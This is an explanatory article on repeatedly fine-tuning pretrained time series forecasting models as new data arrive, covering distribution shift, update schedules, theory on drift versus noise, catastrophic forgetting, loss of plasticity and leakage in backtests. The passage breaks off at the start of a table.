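# Rolling-window incremental fine-tuning of pretrained forecasting models under distribution shift

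## How the procedure works

Rolling-window incremental fine-tuning keeps a forecasting model current as new data arrive. It starts with a neural network already trained on a large and varied collection of time series. The user trains that network a little further on the one series of interest and forecasts the next stretch. Once the true values for that stretch are in, the user trains the network on them too and forecasts the following stretch, repeating these steps for as long as the series continues. People retrain the model because time series change. For example, a model that fits electricity demand before a tariff reform may forecast badly after it. Whether repeated training makes forecasts of later, changed data more accurate than simpler uses of the same network depends on the model and the data.

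### Pretrained forecasting models

A time series is a sequence of measurements in time order, such as a shop's daily sales or the hourly load on a power grid. Forecasters used to build a separate model for each series. *Time series foundation models can be few-shot learners* (Sen and Zhou, 2025) describes this approach as slow and requiring a lot of expertise. A pretrained forecasting model replaces the separate models with one network, trained in a single very large run on many unrelated series. The network can then forecast series it was not trained on. Researchers mostly call these networks time series foundation models.

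Google's TimesFM is among the best-known pretrained forecasting models. Its newest version has 330 million weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and Jain and Sen (2026) report in *TimesFM-3* that it was trained on more than a trillion real and synthetic time points. But a model's size is a poor guide to its accuracy. *Timestral* (2026) introduced four models from the French company Mistral, the largest with 209 million weights. On three public benchmarks, the two largest beat every rival in Mistral's comparison, including models with billions of weights.

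At forecast time the network receives the context, which is the most recent $L$ observations, and returns values for the horizon, the next $H$ time steps:

$$\hat{y}_{t+1},\dots,\hat{y}_{t+H} = f_{\theta}(y_{t-L+1},\dots,y_t)$$

Here $t$ is the present and $\theta$ stands for all the weights. Many models return several quantiles for each step, giving a range as well as a central forecast.

Zero-shot forecasting means running this function with the pretrained weights, $\theta_0$, as the laboratory released them. Google Cloud's *The TimesFM model* presents it to customers as a way to forecast without creating or training their own model. Fine-tuning means continuing the training from $\theta_0$ on data from the series the user wants to forecast. Sliding a window along that series one step at a time gives training pairs, each made of a context and the values that followed it. The network forecasts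 from the context, a loss function measures the gap between the forecast and the true values, and the optimiser moves the weights slightly in the direction that shrinks the gap. A stretch of $n$ observations yields $n-L-H+1$ pairs, so short stretches provide few training examples.

### Two things that can change

The input $X$ is the context plus any side information, such as the weather, and $Y$ is the outcome. A distribution shift can change the distribution of the inputs, $P(X)$, or how the outcome depends on them, $P(Y \mid X)$. Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift*, call these covariate shift and concept shift. They class sensor replacement, recalibration and seasonal changes as covariate shift, and outside interventions and regime changes as concept shift.

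In an unusually hot summer, an ice cream kiosk might sell three times its normal amount every day but keep the same weekly pattern, with Saturday sales still about twice Friday's. The inputs are then higher than any the kiosk has recorded, but the relationship between one week's sales and the next hasn't changed. If instead the town opens a Sunday market beside the kiosk, sales from Monday to Saturday might look the same as before while Sunday becomes the busiest day of the week, so the same inputs now lead to a different outcome.

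Forecasting models already have a simple way to handle a change like the hot summer. They subtract the mean of the context and divide by its standard deviation before forecasting, then reverse the operation on the output, so a tripled week looks like any other week. *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (Zhao, Liu and Prakash, 2025) points out that most existing work on shift in forecasting uses this sort of normalisation, which addresses changes in the series' own distribution but largely not changes in the dependence. Rescaling cannot turn a quiet Sunday into a busy one, so the case for changing the weights of a model that already normalises its input rests mostly on events like the market. Huang and colleagues note that the two kinds of change seldom occur separately in real series; a hot summer may also bring tourists who buy on different days.

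### The loop

Goel, Pasricha and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Time-Series AI Model for Realized Volatility Forecasting*, ran the procedure on stock-market data in a form that serves well as the standard one:

1. Take a long first stretch of the series and split it in time order, with the earlier part for training and the last part as a validation slice.
2. Fine-tune from the pretrained weights on the training part. After each pass through the data (an epoch), measure the error on the validation slice. Stop once that error has failed to improve for a set number of epochs, and keep the weights from the best one. This is early stopping.
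3. With those weights, forecast the next segment, which is a consecutive block of observations that has played no part in training so far. The context slides forward with every forecast.
4. Score the forecasts against what happened.
5. Turn the same segment into training data, again with its last part as a validation slice.
6. Continue training from the latest weights on that segment, and go back to step 3.

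Goel and colleagues put 50% of the data in the first segment (40% for training and 10% for validation) and 20% in each later segment (16% and 4%), which allowed three rounds of fine-tuning.

As a formula, round $k$ starts at the weights $\theta_{k-1}$ that the previous round left behind and takes a series of small steps:

$$\theta^{(0)}=\theta_{k-1},\qquad \theta^{(s)}=\theta^{(s-1)}-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta}\,\frac{1}{|B_s|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B_s}\ell\big(f_{\theta^{(s-1)}}(x),\,y\big),\qquad \theta_k=\theta^{(s^*)}$$

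Here $B_s$ is a small batch of pairs from the training part of the newest segment, $\ell$ is the loss (such as squared error), $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $s^*$ is the step with the lowest validation error. If $s=0$ counts as a candidate for $s^*$, the weights stay the same in any round where no update lowers the validation error.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Temporal Plasticity in Foundation Time Series Models for Incremental Fine-tuning*, write the update more compactly, as a minimisation over the newest data $D_k$:

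$$\theta_k=\arg\min_{\theta}\frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_k}\ell\big(f_{\theta}(x),y\big)$$

As written, this minimum does not depend on $\theta_{k-1}$. The old weights affect the result only because gradient descent starts from them and stops after a limited number of steps. The network retains what it learned in pretraining and earlier rounds because those steps are few and small; the objective has no term that preserves it. This is why the standard concerns about the method are catastrophic forgetting (losing accuracy on earlier kinds of data) and loss of plasticity (a falling ability to learn from new data after many rounds).

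The procedure always forecasts first, then observes, then updates the model. Huang and colleagues call this predict-then-update, and they stress that the true values arrive late by the length of the horizon. With a 30-day horizon, a forecast made on day 600 cannot be fully checked until day 630, and the newest complete training pair available on day 600 has a context that ended on day 570. Training on anything newer would be leakage. With a long horizon, every update therefore reflects slightly outdated conditions, and Huang and colleagues argue for cautious updates because the regime that produced the late values may already have passed.

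### A worked schedule

For example, a series might have 1,000 daily observations and a forecast horizon of one day. The first round uses 500 days, each later segment has 100 days, and the last fifth of each block is used for validation.

| Round | Starting weights | Training days | Validation days | Test days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pretrained | 1–400 | 401–500 | 501–600 |
| 2 | from round 1 | 501–580 | 581–600 | 601–700 |
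| 3 | from round 2 | 601–680 | 681–700 | 701–800 |
| 4 | from round 3 | 701–780 | 781–800 | 801–900 |
| 5 | from round 4 | 801–880 | 881–900 | 901–1,000 |

The model is tested once on each day from 501 onwards, before any training on that day. The last hundred days could be used for a sixth round of fine-tuning, but the resulting weights could not be evaluated until later data arrived.

The weights do not change during the first test segment, so the forecast for day 600 uses a context that runs up to day 599 but weights last trained on day 400. In later rounds, the gap between the last training day and the last forecast day of a segment is 120 days. Part of this gap comes from the validation slice. Days 581 to 600 are the closest to the second test segment, but they are used only to decide when training stops, not to update the weights. In *Foundation vs. Specialized Models*, Karaouli, Coquenet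 and colleagues (2025) used early stopping once to set the number of epochs for each model and dataset, then reused that number in all their later experiments. A user who does the same can train on the whole of each new segment, but the stopping point no longer adapts to the data.

Later rounds also have very little training data. With a context of 64 days, the first 400 days give 336 training pairs, but the 80 training days of a later segment give only 16 if each pair has to lie wholly inside them. The contexts can legitimately reach back into earlier days, because those days are in the past, and this raises the number to 80. Karaouli and colleagues used a context of 256 and a horizon of 128. With that setting, the outcome part of a single pair would be longer than the 80 training days, so the segments would have to be longer.

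Liu and colleagues cut each series into ten segments and split each segment 6:2:2 into training, validation and test parts. A segment of their hourly flight data covers about 110 days, so the network trained on roughly 66 days and was tested on a period of about 22 days that began about 22 days after the training data ended. This measures how well an update works over the following few weeks, whereas in the schedule above the same update is used for the whole next segment.

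### Other ways to use the same network over time

Incremental fine-tuning has several simpler or more thorough alternatives. The table shows what each method would have done in the invented series before forecasting days 801 to 900, and how many days of data it would process over all five rounds with a single pass per round.

| Way of using the model | Starting weights | Data behind the forecast weights | Days processed, rounds 1–5 |
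|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | pretrained | none from this series | 0 |
| One-off fine-tuning | pretrained | days 1–500 | 500 |
| Incremental fine-tuning | from round 3 | days 701–800, after earlier rounds on 1–700 | 900 |
| Full retraining, fixed-length window | pretrained | days 301–800 | 2,500 |
| Full retraining, expanding window | pretrained | days 1–800 | 3,500 |

In every row the context for day 850 ends on day 849. This is easy to overlook in the case of zero-shot use, where the weights never change but new data reach the network with each forecast. Mistral's *Timestral* report gives a useful account of what happens then. Suppose some unknown process $f$ generates the series. A good probabilistic forecast averages over all the processes that could have produced the context, each with a weight for its plausibility:

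$$p(y_{\text{future}}\mid \text{context})=\int p(y_{\text{future}}\mid \text{context},f)\;p(f\mid \text{context})\,df$$

Pretraining teaches the network to approximate this integral in one pass. The training corpus supplies the prior, meaning how likely each process is before any context is given, and the network combines that prior with the context to make a forecast. Once the kiosk's context includes four or five market Sundays, a zero-shot model may well forecast that the next one will be busy. Fine-tuning instead changes the prior. On this account, it should help mainly where the context is too short or too noisy to reveal the new pattern, or where the pretraining corpus contained little like it. The input can also include more than the series' own history. Sen and Zhou continued the pretraining of TimesFM so that the network could use extra examples supplied at forecast time.

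One-off fine-tuning adapts the network to the series once, on early data, and then keeps the weights fixed. This takes little compute and prevents the weights from drifting, but after a real change in the dependence the weights stay wrong, and the model can compensate only through its context.

Full retraining goes back to the original weights each time and trains on all the data so far. Liu and colleagues regard it as the strongest option for small networks that start from random weights, but they are less sure about pretrained networks, where they warn that it can lower accuracy and takes a lot of computation. An expanding window keeps all the data, whereas a fixed-length window drops the oldest observations as new ones come in. Econometricians usually mean the fixed-length version by "rolling window". Goel and colleagues define the term that way, although they re-estimated the coefficients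 of their econometric benchmarks on an expanding 50%, 70% and 90% of the data. Re-estimating a regression with four coefficients this way takes little computation, but retraining a network with hundreds of millions of weights takes a lot, and the amount grows with every round.

These arrangements differ mainly in how they treat old data. An expanding window counts observations from day 10 and day 790 equally, while a fixed-length window drops the one from day 10. Incremental fine-tuning keeps no old observations, so they affect the model only through the weights carried over from earlier updates. Their influence fades at a rate that depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and how different the new data are, so no one sets it directly.

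### Choices the user has to make

Which weights move is the largest decision. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models*, write the general case as $\theta^{\star}=\theta_0+\Delta\theta$, where $\Delta\theta$ can cover the whole network or a small part of it. At one end every weight is free. A cheaper option, called linear probing, freezes the transformer layers that make up the body of the network and trains only what surrounds them; Xie and colleagues put the volatility study by Goel and colleagues in this class. Another is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds a trainable correction to it:

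$$h = Wx + BAx$$

$B$ starts at zero, so the correction initially leaves the network unchanged. $A$ and $B$ are thin, so for a 768 by 768 matrix and a rank of 8, the correction has 12,288 trainable numbers, about 2% of the 589,824 in $W$. When fine-tuning repeats, the user also has to decide what to do with the correction between rounds. Training the same $A$ and $B$ further keeps the total change at rank 8. Merging $BA$ into $W$ and starting a new pair each round lets the rank of the total change grow by up to 8 each time, which constrains the model less.

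Laglil, Pracca and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*, compared these options in one-off fine-tuning across 95 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon. They scored each model by its quantile loss relative to a naive forecast that repeats the last season, so lower is better. For Chronos 2, Amazon's model with 120 million weights, full fine-tuning worsened the score on small datasets from 0.423 to 0.577, and LoRA worsened it to 0.477. On large datasets, LoRA helped slightly (0.301 against 0.310 for zero-shot use), but full fine-tuning still did not. For IBM's much smaller TTM, full fine-tuning gave the best result on large datasets, 0.350 against 0.355, and LoRA did a little worse. All runs used one fixed budget of up to 4,000 gradient steps and one set of learning rates per model, which Laglil and colleagues concede may explain part of the damage to Chronos 2.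 Still, a segment in a rolling schedule is usually a small dataset, where Chronos 2 fared worst. Xie and colleagues similarly recommend full fine-tuning only for severe shifts with plenty of data.

The learning rate and the number of steps together determine how far the weights move in a round. Liu and colleagues used a rate of $10^{-4}$ for ten epochs. Goel and colleagues decayed the rate from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-4}$ and trained for up to 100 epochs, stopping after five without improvement. Karaouli and colleagues searched over $10^{-3}$, $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-5}$. These settings are mostly for a single fine-tuning run. Rolling-window fine-tuning repeats the run, so a rate that is harmless once may move the weights far from $\theta_0$ after ten rounds.

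Segment length determines how old the weights can get and how much data each update uses. With short segments, the model tracks changes closely but risks fitting noise. Goel and colleagues used long segments, each a fifth of a stock index's history from 2000 to 2021, or more than four years of trading days, so within a segment the model had to adapt mostly through its context. Liu and colleagues used segments of three weeks to four months. *SWIFT* (2026) describes fine-tuning for each individual forecast, using only the observations available at that moment.

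Finally, the user can mix stored older examples into each round, a method called replay, instead of training only on the newest segment. The variant that Karaouli and colleagues tested keeps a fixed-size buffer of past contexts and the forecasts the network made from them. Random sampling keeps the buffer representative of all the data so far. During each new round, an extra loss term penalises the network when its forecasts for those contexts differ from the stored ones. The buffer requires some memory and some extra computation per step, far less than full retraining.

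Many users build prediction intervals from a model's past errors. With any of these settings, an update changes the errors, so the old intervals can be wrong for the updated model. Xie and colleagues advise recalibrating the intervals after every update.

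## What theory says about when an update helps

When a round of fine-tuning moves the weights further towards the newest segment, they become less outdated but also fit more of that segment's noise. Statisticians and econometricians have studied this trade-off for decades, mostly in models far smaller than a neural network, and only part of their theory carries over to a network with hundreds of millions of weights.

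### A toy model

The trade-off appears even when the model is a single number. The example below is invented, but it uses the algebra of exponential smoothing, a forecasting method from the 1950s.

Suppose a series has a constant mean $\mu_k$ throughout segment $k$. Between segments the mean takes a random step with variance $q$, which measures drift. The user sees only the segment's average $x_k$, which misses the true mean by a random amount with variance $r$, the noise. The forecast is the current estimate $m$, and each update moves it a fraction $a$ of the way to the newest average:

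$$m_k = m_{k-1} + a\,(x_k - m_{k-1})$$

With $a=0$ the model is frozen, and with $a=1$ it forgets everything except the newest segment.

Let $E_k$ be the expected squared gap between $m_k$ and the mean of the next segment, $\mu_{k+1}$. This is an excess error, on top of the scatter of single observations that no forecast can remove. The gap has three independent parts: what remains of the old gap, the noise that the update let in, and the new step of the mean. Their variances add up:

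$$E_k=(1-a)^2E_{k-1}+a^2r+q$$

After many rounds $E$ settles at a fixed value. Setting $E_k=E_{k-1}$ gives that steady error, and minimising it over $a$ gives the best fraction:

$$E=\frac{a^2r+q}{a(2-a)},\qquad \frac{a^2}{1-a}=\frac{q}{r}$$

So the best fraction depends only on the ratio of drift to noise, and it is 0.5 when $r=1$ and $q=0.5$. The table gives the excess error for this case and two others.

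| Fraction $a$ | Drifting mean ($q=0.5$, $r=1$) | Constant mean ($q=0$, $r=1$) | Mean alternating between +1 and −1, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (frozen) | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and so on | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

In the drifting case, updating too little does worse than updating too much, with an error of 2.7 at $a=0.1$ against 1.5 at $a=1$. The frozen model starts exact, and its error grows by 0.5 with every segment. A model that has reached its steady error of 1.0 after many updates at $a=0.5$ does worse than the frozen model on the first segment, ties it on the second and does better from the third. If the updating model also starts exact, its errors on the first three segments are 0.5, 0.88 and 0.97, so it pulls ahead on the second. At $a=1$, it would not pull ahead until the fourth.

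If the mean never changes, updating a model that starts out exact can only make it less accurate, because each update adds noise and there is no drift to correct.

A user deciding about one particular round can ask something simpler: is the next forecast better with this update than without it? Write $E$ for the error that the current weights made on the segment that has just arrived. Updating gives $(1-a)^2E+a^2r+q$ on the next segment and leaving the weights alone gives $E+q$, so the update helps exactly when

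$$a<\frac{2E}{E+r}$$

and the best single move is $a=E/(E+r)$. The drift $q$ has dropped out, since the next step of the mean hits both versions equally. What counts is how wrong the weights already are, compared with how noisy the new segment is. If pretraining left an error of 9 against a noise of 1, the first round should move 90% of the way. That brings the error down to 1.4, and the next round should move only 58%. A single learning rate for all rounds, which is what most schedules use, is therefore unlikely to be best in every round.

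Delay also adds error. If the newest usable data are one segment old, as can happen with a long horizon, the mean takes one more step before the forecast, and the best error in the example rises from 1.0 to 1.5. Doubling the segment length roughly doubles the drift between segments and halves the noise in each average, so $q/r$ quadruples. In the example, the best fraction would rise from 0.5 to 0.73.

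### Drift that reverses

Assuming a random walk favours updating, because the newest segment is then always the best guide to the next one. In the last column of the table, the mean instead alternates between +1 and −1, so each update pulls the estimate towards the value that is about to disappear. The steady error is $4/(2-a)^2$, which is smallest at $a=0$, so a model that stays at the long-run average of zero has a lower error than any model that updates. A model frozen at +1 would have an average error of 2.0, which is worse than gentle updating. Updating can help when reversals are less frequent. If the mean holds for $L$ segments before it flips, a model with $a=1$ and no noise has an error of 4 once in every $L$ segments, so it has a lower average error than the model fixed at zero when $L$ is greater than four.

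Zhao, Kong and Shen (2023) remark in *DoubleAdapt* that stock prices can overreact to good news and drift back in the following weeks, so a model that closely fits the latest data also fits the overreaction. They plot the monthly distributions of Chinese stock data and find that in some months the newest data partly indicate the next month's distribution, while in others an abrupt shift makes them misleading. They conclude that incremental learning does well only if the newest data and the next data always differ little, which is a stronger condition than most users of the method state.

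### How much of the past to use

Econometricians usually pose the trade-off as a choice of window. A regression's coefficients changed at some date, and the forecaster has to decide how much data from before the break to keep. The standard answer was none. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that this can be wrong, because old observations bias the coefficients but also make them less noisy. For one predictor whose coefficient changes from $\beta_1$ to $\beta_2$, they derive the expected squared forecast error:

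$$\sigma^2+\omega^2(\beta_1-\beta_2)^2\,\frac{v_1(v_1+2)}{v(v+2)}+\frac{\sigma^2}{v-2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, $\omega^2$ the predictor's variance, $v_1$ the number of pre-break observations in the window and $v$ the total number. The middle term is the error from using pre-break data, and the last is the error from having few data. Suppose both variances are 1 and 20 observations have arrived since the break. If the coefficient changed by 0.2, adding 40 pre-break observations cuts the error above $\sigma^2$ from 0.056 to 0.035. If it changed by 0.5, the best number to add is two, and they reduce the error only slightly.

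Pesaran and Timmermann also find that old data are more useful when noise increases at the break. If a crash raises the volatility of a financial series but leaves the underlying relationship unchanged, the new data are noisier and the case for a small update is stronger than before, even though the urge to retrain is strong.

The derivation requires predictors that are independent of the noise at all times. The two economists concede that this is often unrealistic, and it fails for any model that forecasts a series from its own past, as every pretrained forecasting model does. In simulations without the assumption, with samples of 100 to 200 observations, the best method depended on the size of the break. After a large break, estimating its date and using only later data did well. After a small one, it was better to average forecasts from windows of many lengths without estimating the date.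 When there was no break, methods that searched over windows without first dating a break lost two or three per cent in accuracy. Pesaran and Pick (2011), in *Forecast combination across estimation windows*, later proved for random walks and a simple regression that such averaging beats any single window for all but the smallest breaks.

Machine-learning theorists have studied gradual drift instead. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, start from a known result about classifiers. Let $\nu$ be the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of classifiers is, and let the distribution change by at most $\Delta$ per observation. Training on the $w$ newest observations gives an error of about $\sqrt{\nu/w}$ from noise and at most about $w\Delta$ from drift. Balancing the two gives

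$$w\approx(\nu/\Delta^2)^{1/3},\qquad \text{error}\approx(\nu\Delta)^{1/3}$$

An eightfold increase in drift thus cuts the best window to a quarter and doubles the error. But nobody knows $\Delta$, and *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) notes that nobody can estimate the drift error from the data when each moment supplies a single observation. Mazzetto and Upfal choose a window without knowing $\Delta$. They start with the newest observation and double the window for as long as the shorter and longer windows differ by no more than noise would explain. The chosen window may be much longer or shorter than the ideal one, but with high probability its error is within a constant factor of the lowest that their bound allows for any window. They also prove that, for classifiers, no algorithm can do essentially better in the worst case.

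They also construct a case, like the earlier alternating mean but with small steps, in which the distribution moves by $\Delta$ at every step but keeps moving back. Every past distribution is then within $\Delta$ of the present one, and the right choice is to use all the history.

Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, apply the same idea by testing forecasting loss directly. They widen the window step by step and, at each width, use the most recent data to compare a model fitted to the whole window with models fitted to shorter ones. They keep the longest window whose model is not significantly worse. In a staffing problem using data on New York emergency visits, a rule that relied on data more than six months old cost twice as much as one that used only the previous week. Choosing the window adaptively cut costs by 3% to 64% compared with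 various benchmarks.

Their main theorem bounds the total excess loss, up to logarithmic factors, by $J(d/B+1)$. Here $d$ is the number of parameters, $B$ is the number of observations per period, and $J$ is the number of stretches within which the best parameters move by less than the noise in estimating them. A series whose best parameters constantly shift by tiny amounts can count as a single stretch, so only changes large enough to distinguish from the noise increase the bound.

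These theorems fit large networks badly. Both require independent observations, but neighbouring training pairs from one series overlap almost completely. Huang and Wang's sharper bound needs an expected loss that curves upwards everywhere with a single minimum. Their weaker bound drops convexity but still requires finding the best fit for each window, which gradient descent on a network does not guarantee. The worst problem is model size. If the 330 million weights of the newest TimesFM stand in roughly for $\nu$, a drift of 0.001 gives an error of about 69, although the error cannot exceed 1. The formulas therefore cannot set a segment length for a pretrained model. More drift probably still calls for less history, and a more flexible model for more, but pretraining must supply much of what the theorems assume is learned from the data.

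The theorems also apply better to full retraining on a chosen window than to incremental fine-tuning, which gradually reduces the influence of old data. In the toy model, updating with fraction $a$ reduces noise as much as an equal-weight average over $(2-a)/a$ segments, which is three segments at $a=0.5$ and nineteen at $a=0.1$.

### From fractions to gradient steps

No one sets $a$ directly when training a network. But suppose the loss on the newest segment is a parabola in one weight, with curvature $h$ and its minimum at the value that fits the segment best. Each gradient step of size $\eta$ then multiplies the distance to that minimum by $1-\eta h$, and after $n$ steps the weight has covered the fraction

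$$a=1-(1-\eta h)^n$$

With $\eta h=0.01$, 69 steps cover half the distance and 459 steps cover 99% of it. Early stopping in effect sets $a$ from data. The validation slice comes after the training part of the segment, so it reflects noise and some drift, but only the drift over that short stretch. If the next segment comes much later, early stopping can easily result in the wrong amount of training.

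Curvature differs between directions, which are combinations of weights that change together. If another direction has a hundredth of the curvature, the same 69 steps move it by 0.7%. Low curvature means that changing the weights in that direction hardly affects the fit to the new segment, so the segment carries little information about it. For example, a kiosk's June sales contain almost no information about Christmas, so the combination of weights that produces a Christmas peak gets almost no gradient from them and stays close to its pretrained value.

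This is why people describe pretrained weights as a prior. A Bayesian who starts with a Gaussian belief centred on the old weights would minimise the loss plus a penalty on moving away from them, and *Maximum a Posteriori Adaptation of Network Parameters in Deep Models* (2015) writes this penalty out for network adaptation. In the one-weight case, with penalty strength $\lambda$, the answer moves the weight by the fraction

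$$a=\frac{h}{h+\lambda}$$

which is also small where $h$ is small. While the moves are small, the two formulas agree if $\lambda\approx 1/(\eta n)$, so more steps or a higher learning rate amount to a weaker prior. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) likewise expects early stopping to resemble such a penalty in some cases, naming quadratic error.

How far the Bayesian analogy for fine-tuning holds is disputed. *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (2026) objects that the theorem usually cited for it covers only linear regression with a Gaussian prior, and that the prior implied by the starting weights may not be a good one. It adds that training for a fixed number of epochs gives no clear way to balance fit to the new data against distance from the starting weights. The optimiser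 also matters. Adam, the usual choice for these networks, rescales each weight's gradient, so it can move weights that plain gradient descent would barely change. The new segment then has more influence on parts of the model that it contains little information about.

Pretraining can also give a model a wrong prior. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) analyses a simplified network whose coefficients are products of weights. If pretraining made a coefficient nonzero when its true value is zero, fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to remove it, whereas a standard penalised regression would shrink it to zero. The mechanism that preserves a useful pretrained pattern, such as a Christmas peak, would also preserve a spurious one. Early stopping, with a rule computed from the gradients, lets the network find true coefficients that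 pretraining missed without adding new false ones.

Theory that covers real architectures relies on strong assumptions. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) describes an earlier extension to pretrained networks, which requires the pretraining task to be so close to the new one that the gradient on the new task vanishes as the network gets wider. After a large shift in the dependence, that gradient is not small.

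### Why networks forget, and when it matters

If new data left every other direction untouched, fine-tuning would never damage old knowledge. It does because one weight serves many patterns. Suppose round $k$ changes the weights by $\delta$. If the old weights were at a minimum of the loss on old data, that loss rises by about

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H_{\text{old}}\,\delta$$

where $H_{\text{old}}$ is the matrix of curvatures of the old loss. The rise is small if the update runs along directions that are flat for the old data, and large if it runs along steep ones. Nothing in the training objective favours flat directions, since the objective contains only new data.

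A model with a single weight $w$ might forecast next week as $w$ times this week. If calm periods need $w=1$ and a slump needs $w=0.6$, fine-tuning on the slump moves the weight to 0.6 and makes forecasts for calm periods 40% too low. A model with separate weights for calm and slump could learn the new value and keep the old one, provided it can tell the two apart from its context. Catastrophic forgetting therefore depends partly on whether the network can identify from its context which conditions apply.

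Liu and colleagues define forgetting in forecasting as a higher loss on the old distribution than on the new one after retraining. This definition is loose because old data that were always harder to forecast would satisfy it without any forgetting. A cleaner test compares the loss on old data before and after the update. Their argument that forgetting matters is still sound, because economic cycles can last for decades and a distribution from the distant past may come back.

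Forgetting hurts accuracy on later data only if old conditions return. When a factory replaces a sensor for good, forgetting the old sensor's quirks does no harm, and remembering them may even slow adaptation. Seasonal conditions do return. A shop that fine-tunes every quarter on only the previous quarter's data trains on autumn to forecast winter and on winter to forecast spring, which is close to the alternating-mean case. It can avoid the problem by making each segment a full year, giving the network a context long enough to include last winter, or mixing older examples into each round. Recessions and heatwaves are harder to handle because they return at irregular intervals and usually lie outside the context. In the toy model with $a=0.5$, only 3% of the original estimate remains after five updates, so a condition that last occurred ten segments ago has almost no effect on the current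 estimate.

### Warm starts

The toy model leaves out another drawback of continued training, which appears even when the data distribution has not changed. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, split image datasets randomly into two halves. They trained one network on the first half until it fitted that data completely, then continued training it on both halves. They trained a second network on both halves from random weights. For an 18-layer network trained with Adam, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.4% after the warm start and 78.0% from scratch. On the harder CIFAR-100, it was 35.0% and 41.4%. Both networks fitted their training data equally well, so the warm start harmed generalisation.

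Logistic regression showed no significant gap. Its loss has a single basin, so the starting point hardly affects where training ends. The same is true of the parabola above, so a theory built on parabolas cannot produce the gap.

Ash and Adams's experiment differs from a rolling schedule in ways that mostly favour the schedule. They kept all the old data and trained to convergence, whereas an incremental round takes a limited number of steps on a small segment. They also pretrained networks on one dataset and then trained them on another. Pretraining often helped when the new data were few, but starting fresh often won once there were many. The crossover point was hard to predict, and for dissimilar datasets a fresh start was sometimes better at any size. A segment of 80 days is well within the range where pretraining helps. Their warning applies more to full retraining, where training to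 convergence on all the data so far may work worse from last round's weights than from the original pretrained ones.

Ash and Adams repaired the damage with a method they call shrink and perturb, which multiplies all the weights by a factor below 1 and adds a little random noise before each round of training. With a factor of 0.6, the network performed as well as one trained from scratch and took much less time to train. In the transfer experiments, a factor of 0.3 did at least as well as the better of the warm and fresh starts, so the user would not have to guess at what point one becomes better than the other.

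### Loss of plasticity

Loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data, can hurt later forecasts even if old conditions never return. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a sequence of thousands of image tasks, each requiring them to distinguish two kinds of object. Early on, the networks reached up to 88% accuracy on test images. By the 2,000th task, they performed about the same as a linear model or worse at every learning rate shown.

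Dohare and colleagues found three changes inside the networks as they lost plasticity. Some units came to output zero for every input. Such a dead unit passes back no gradient, so its incoming weights stop learning. In one experiment, up to a quarter of the units died over 800 tasks. The weights also grew steadily larger, which makes the curvature more uneven. And the units became redundant, so that a few of them could reproduce the output of a whole layer. In the formula for $a$, a dead unit has $h=0$ and therefore $a=0$ however many steps the user takes. Uneven curvature means that no single learning rate suits all directions. The researchers caution that these changes explain only part of the loss of plasticity. Dropout, a common training technique, made plasticity worse without changing any of the three.

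Keeping the weights small reduced the loss of plasticity, as did shrink and perturb. The proposed remedy, which resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values during training, worked best. Loss of plasticity was usually worse with Adam than with plain gradient descent.

Those experiments used small networks, mostly with abrupt switches between unrelated tasks. Markets and power grids usually change more gradually, and Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, argue that the abruptness causes much of the damage. They prove that if the loss landscape changes slightly at each step, gradient descent can follow its minimum as it moves. The proof requires weights already close to a minimum, in a basin that curves upwards in all directions, and it models each change as a linear transformation of the weights that is close to the identity.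 A large network probably has many flat directions, so it meets the curvature condition at best approximately. However, Dohare and colleagues also ran a regression whose inputs changed slowly, and the error still rose over time for all six activation functions they tried, though the network had only five hidden units.

Larger models seem to lose plasticity later. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models of 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in rotation and, after each full cycle, tested how quickly a copy could learn Vietnamese. The two smallest models got worse immediately after the first cycle. The model with 83 million weights improved or held steady until the seventh, and the largest improved by more than 1.5% before it began to decline. The delay grew less than proportionally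 with model size. Training on all the languages mixed together also eventually led to a decline, so a long pretraining run may reduce plasticity before the first round of fine-tuning.

For the 83-million-weight model, seven cycles take about 534,000 gradient steps. At 4,000 steps a round, the budget Laglil and colleagues allowed, a forecaster would need more than 130 rounds to reach that total. A schedule of three to ten rounds is much more likely to suffer from noise, staleness or forgetting. Someone who updates every day for years has more reason to worry, and could periodically fine-tune copies of the current and original weights on the same new segment and compare the results.

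## How to measure gains on later data

Theory cannot predict whether updating will help on a particular series, so the effect has to be tested. These tests are easy to get wrong, and many of the mistakes make updating look better than it is.

### Answers that arrive late

In live use, the true values for a forecast are not all known until the horizon has passed. In a backtest, the researcher already has the whole series, so it is easy to train on those values too early. Lau, Shao and Yeung (2025), in *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage*, found this error in the usual set-up for online forecasting, in which a network updates after every new observation. The table follows their example, with a context of five days and a horizon of four.

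| Day | Leaky set-up | Corrected set-up |
|---|---|---|
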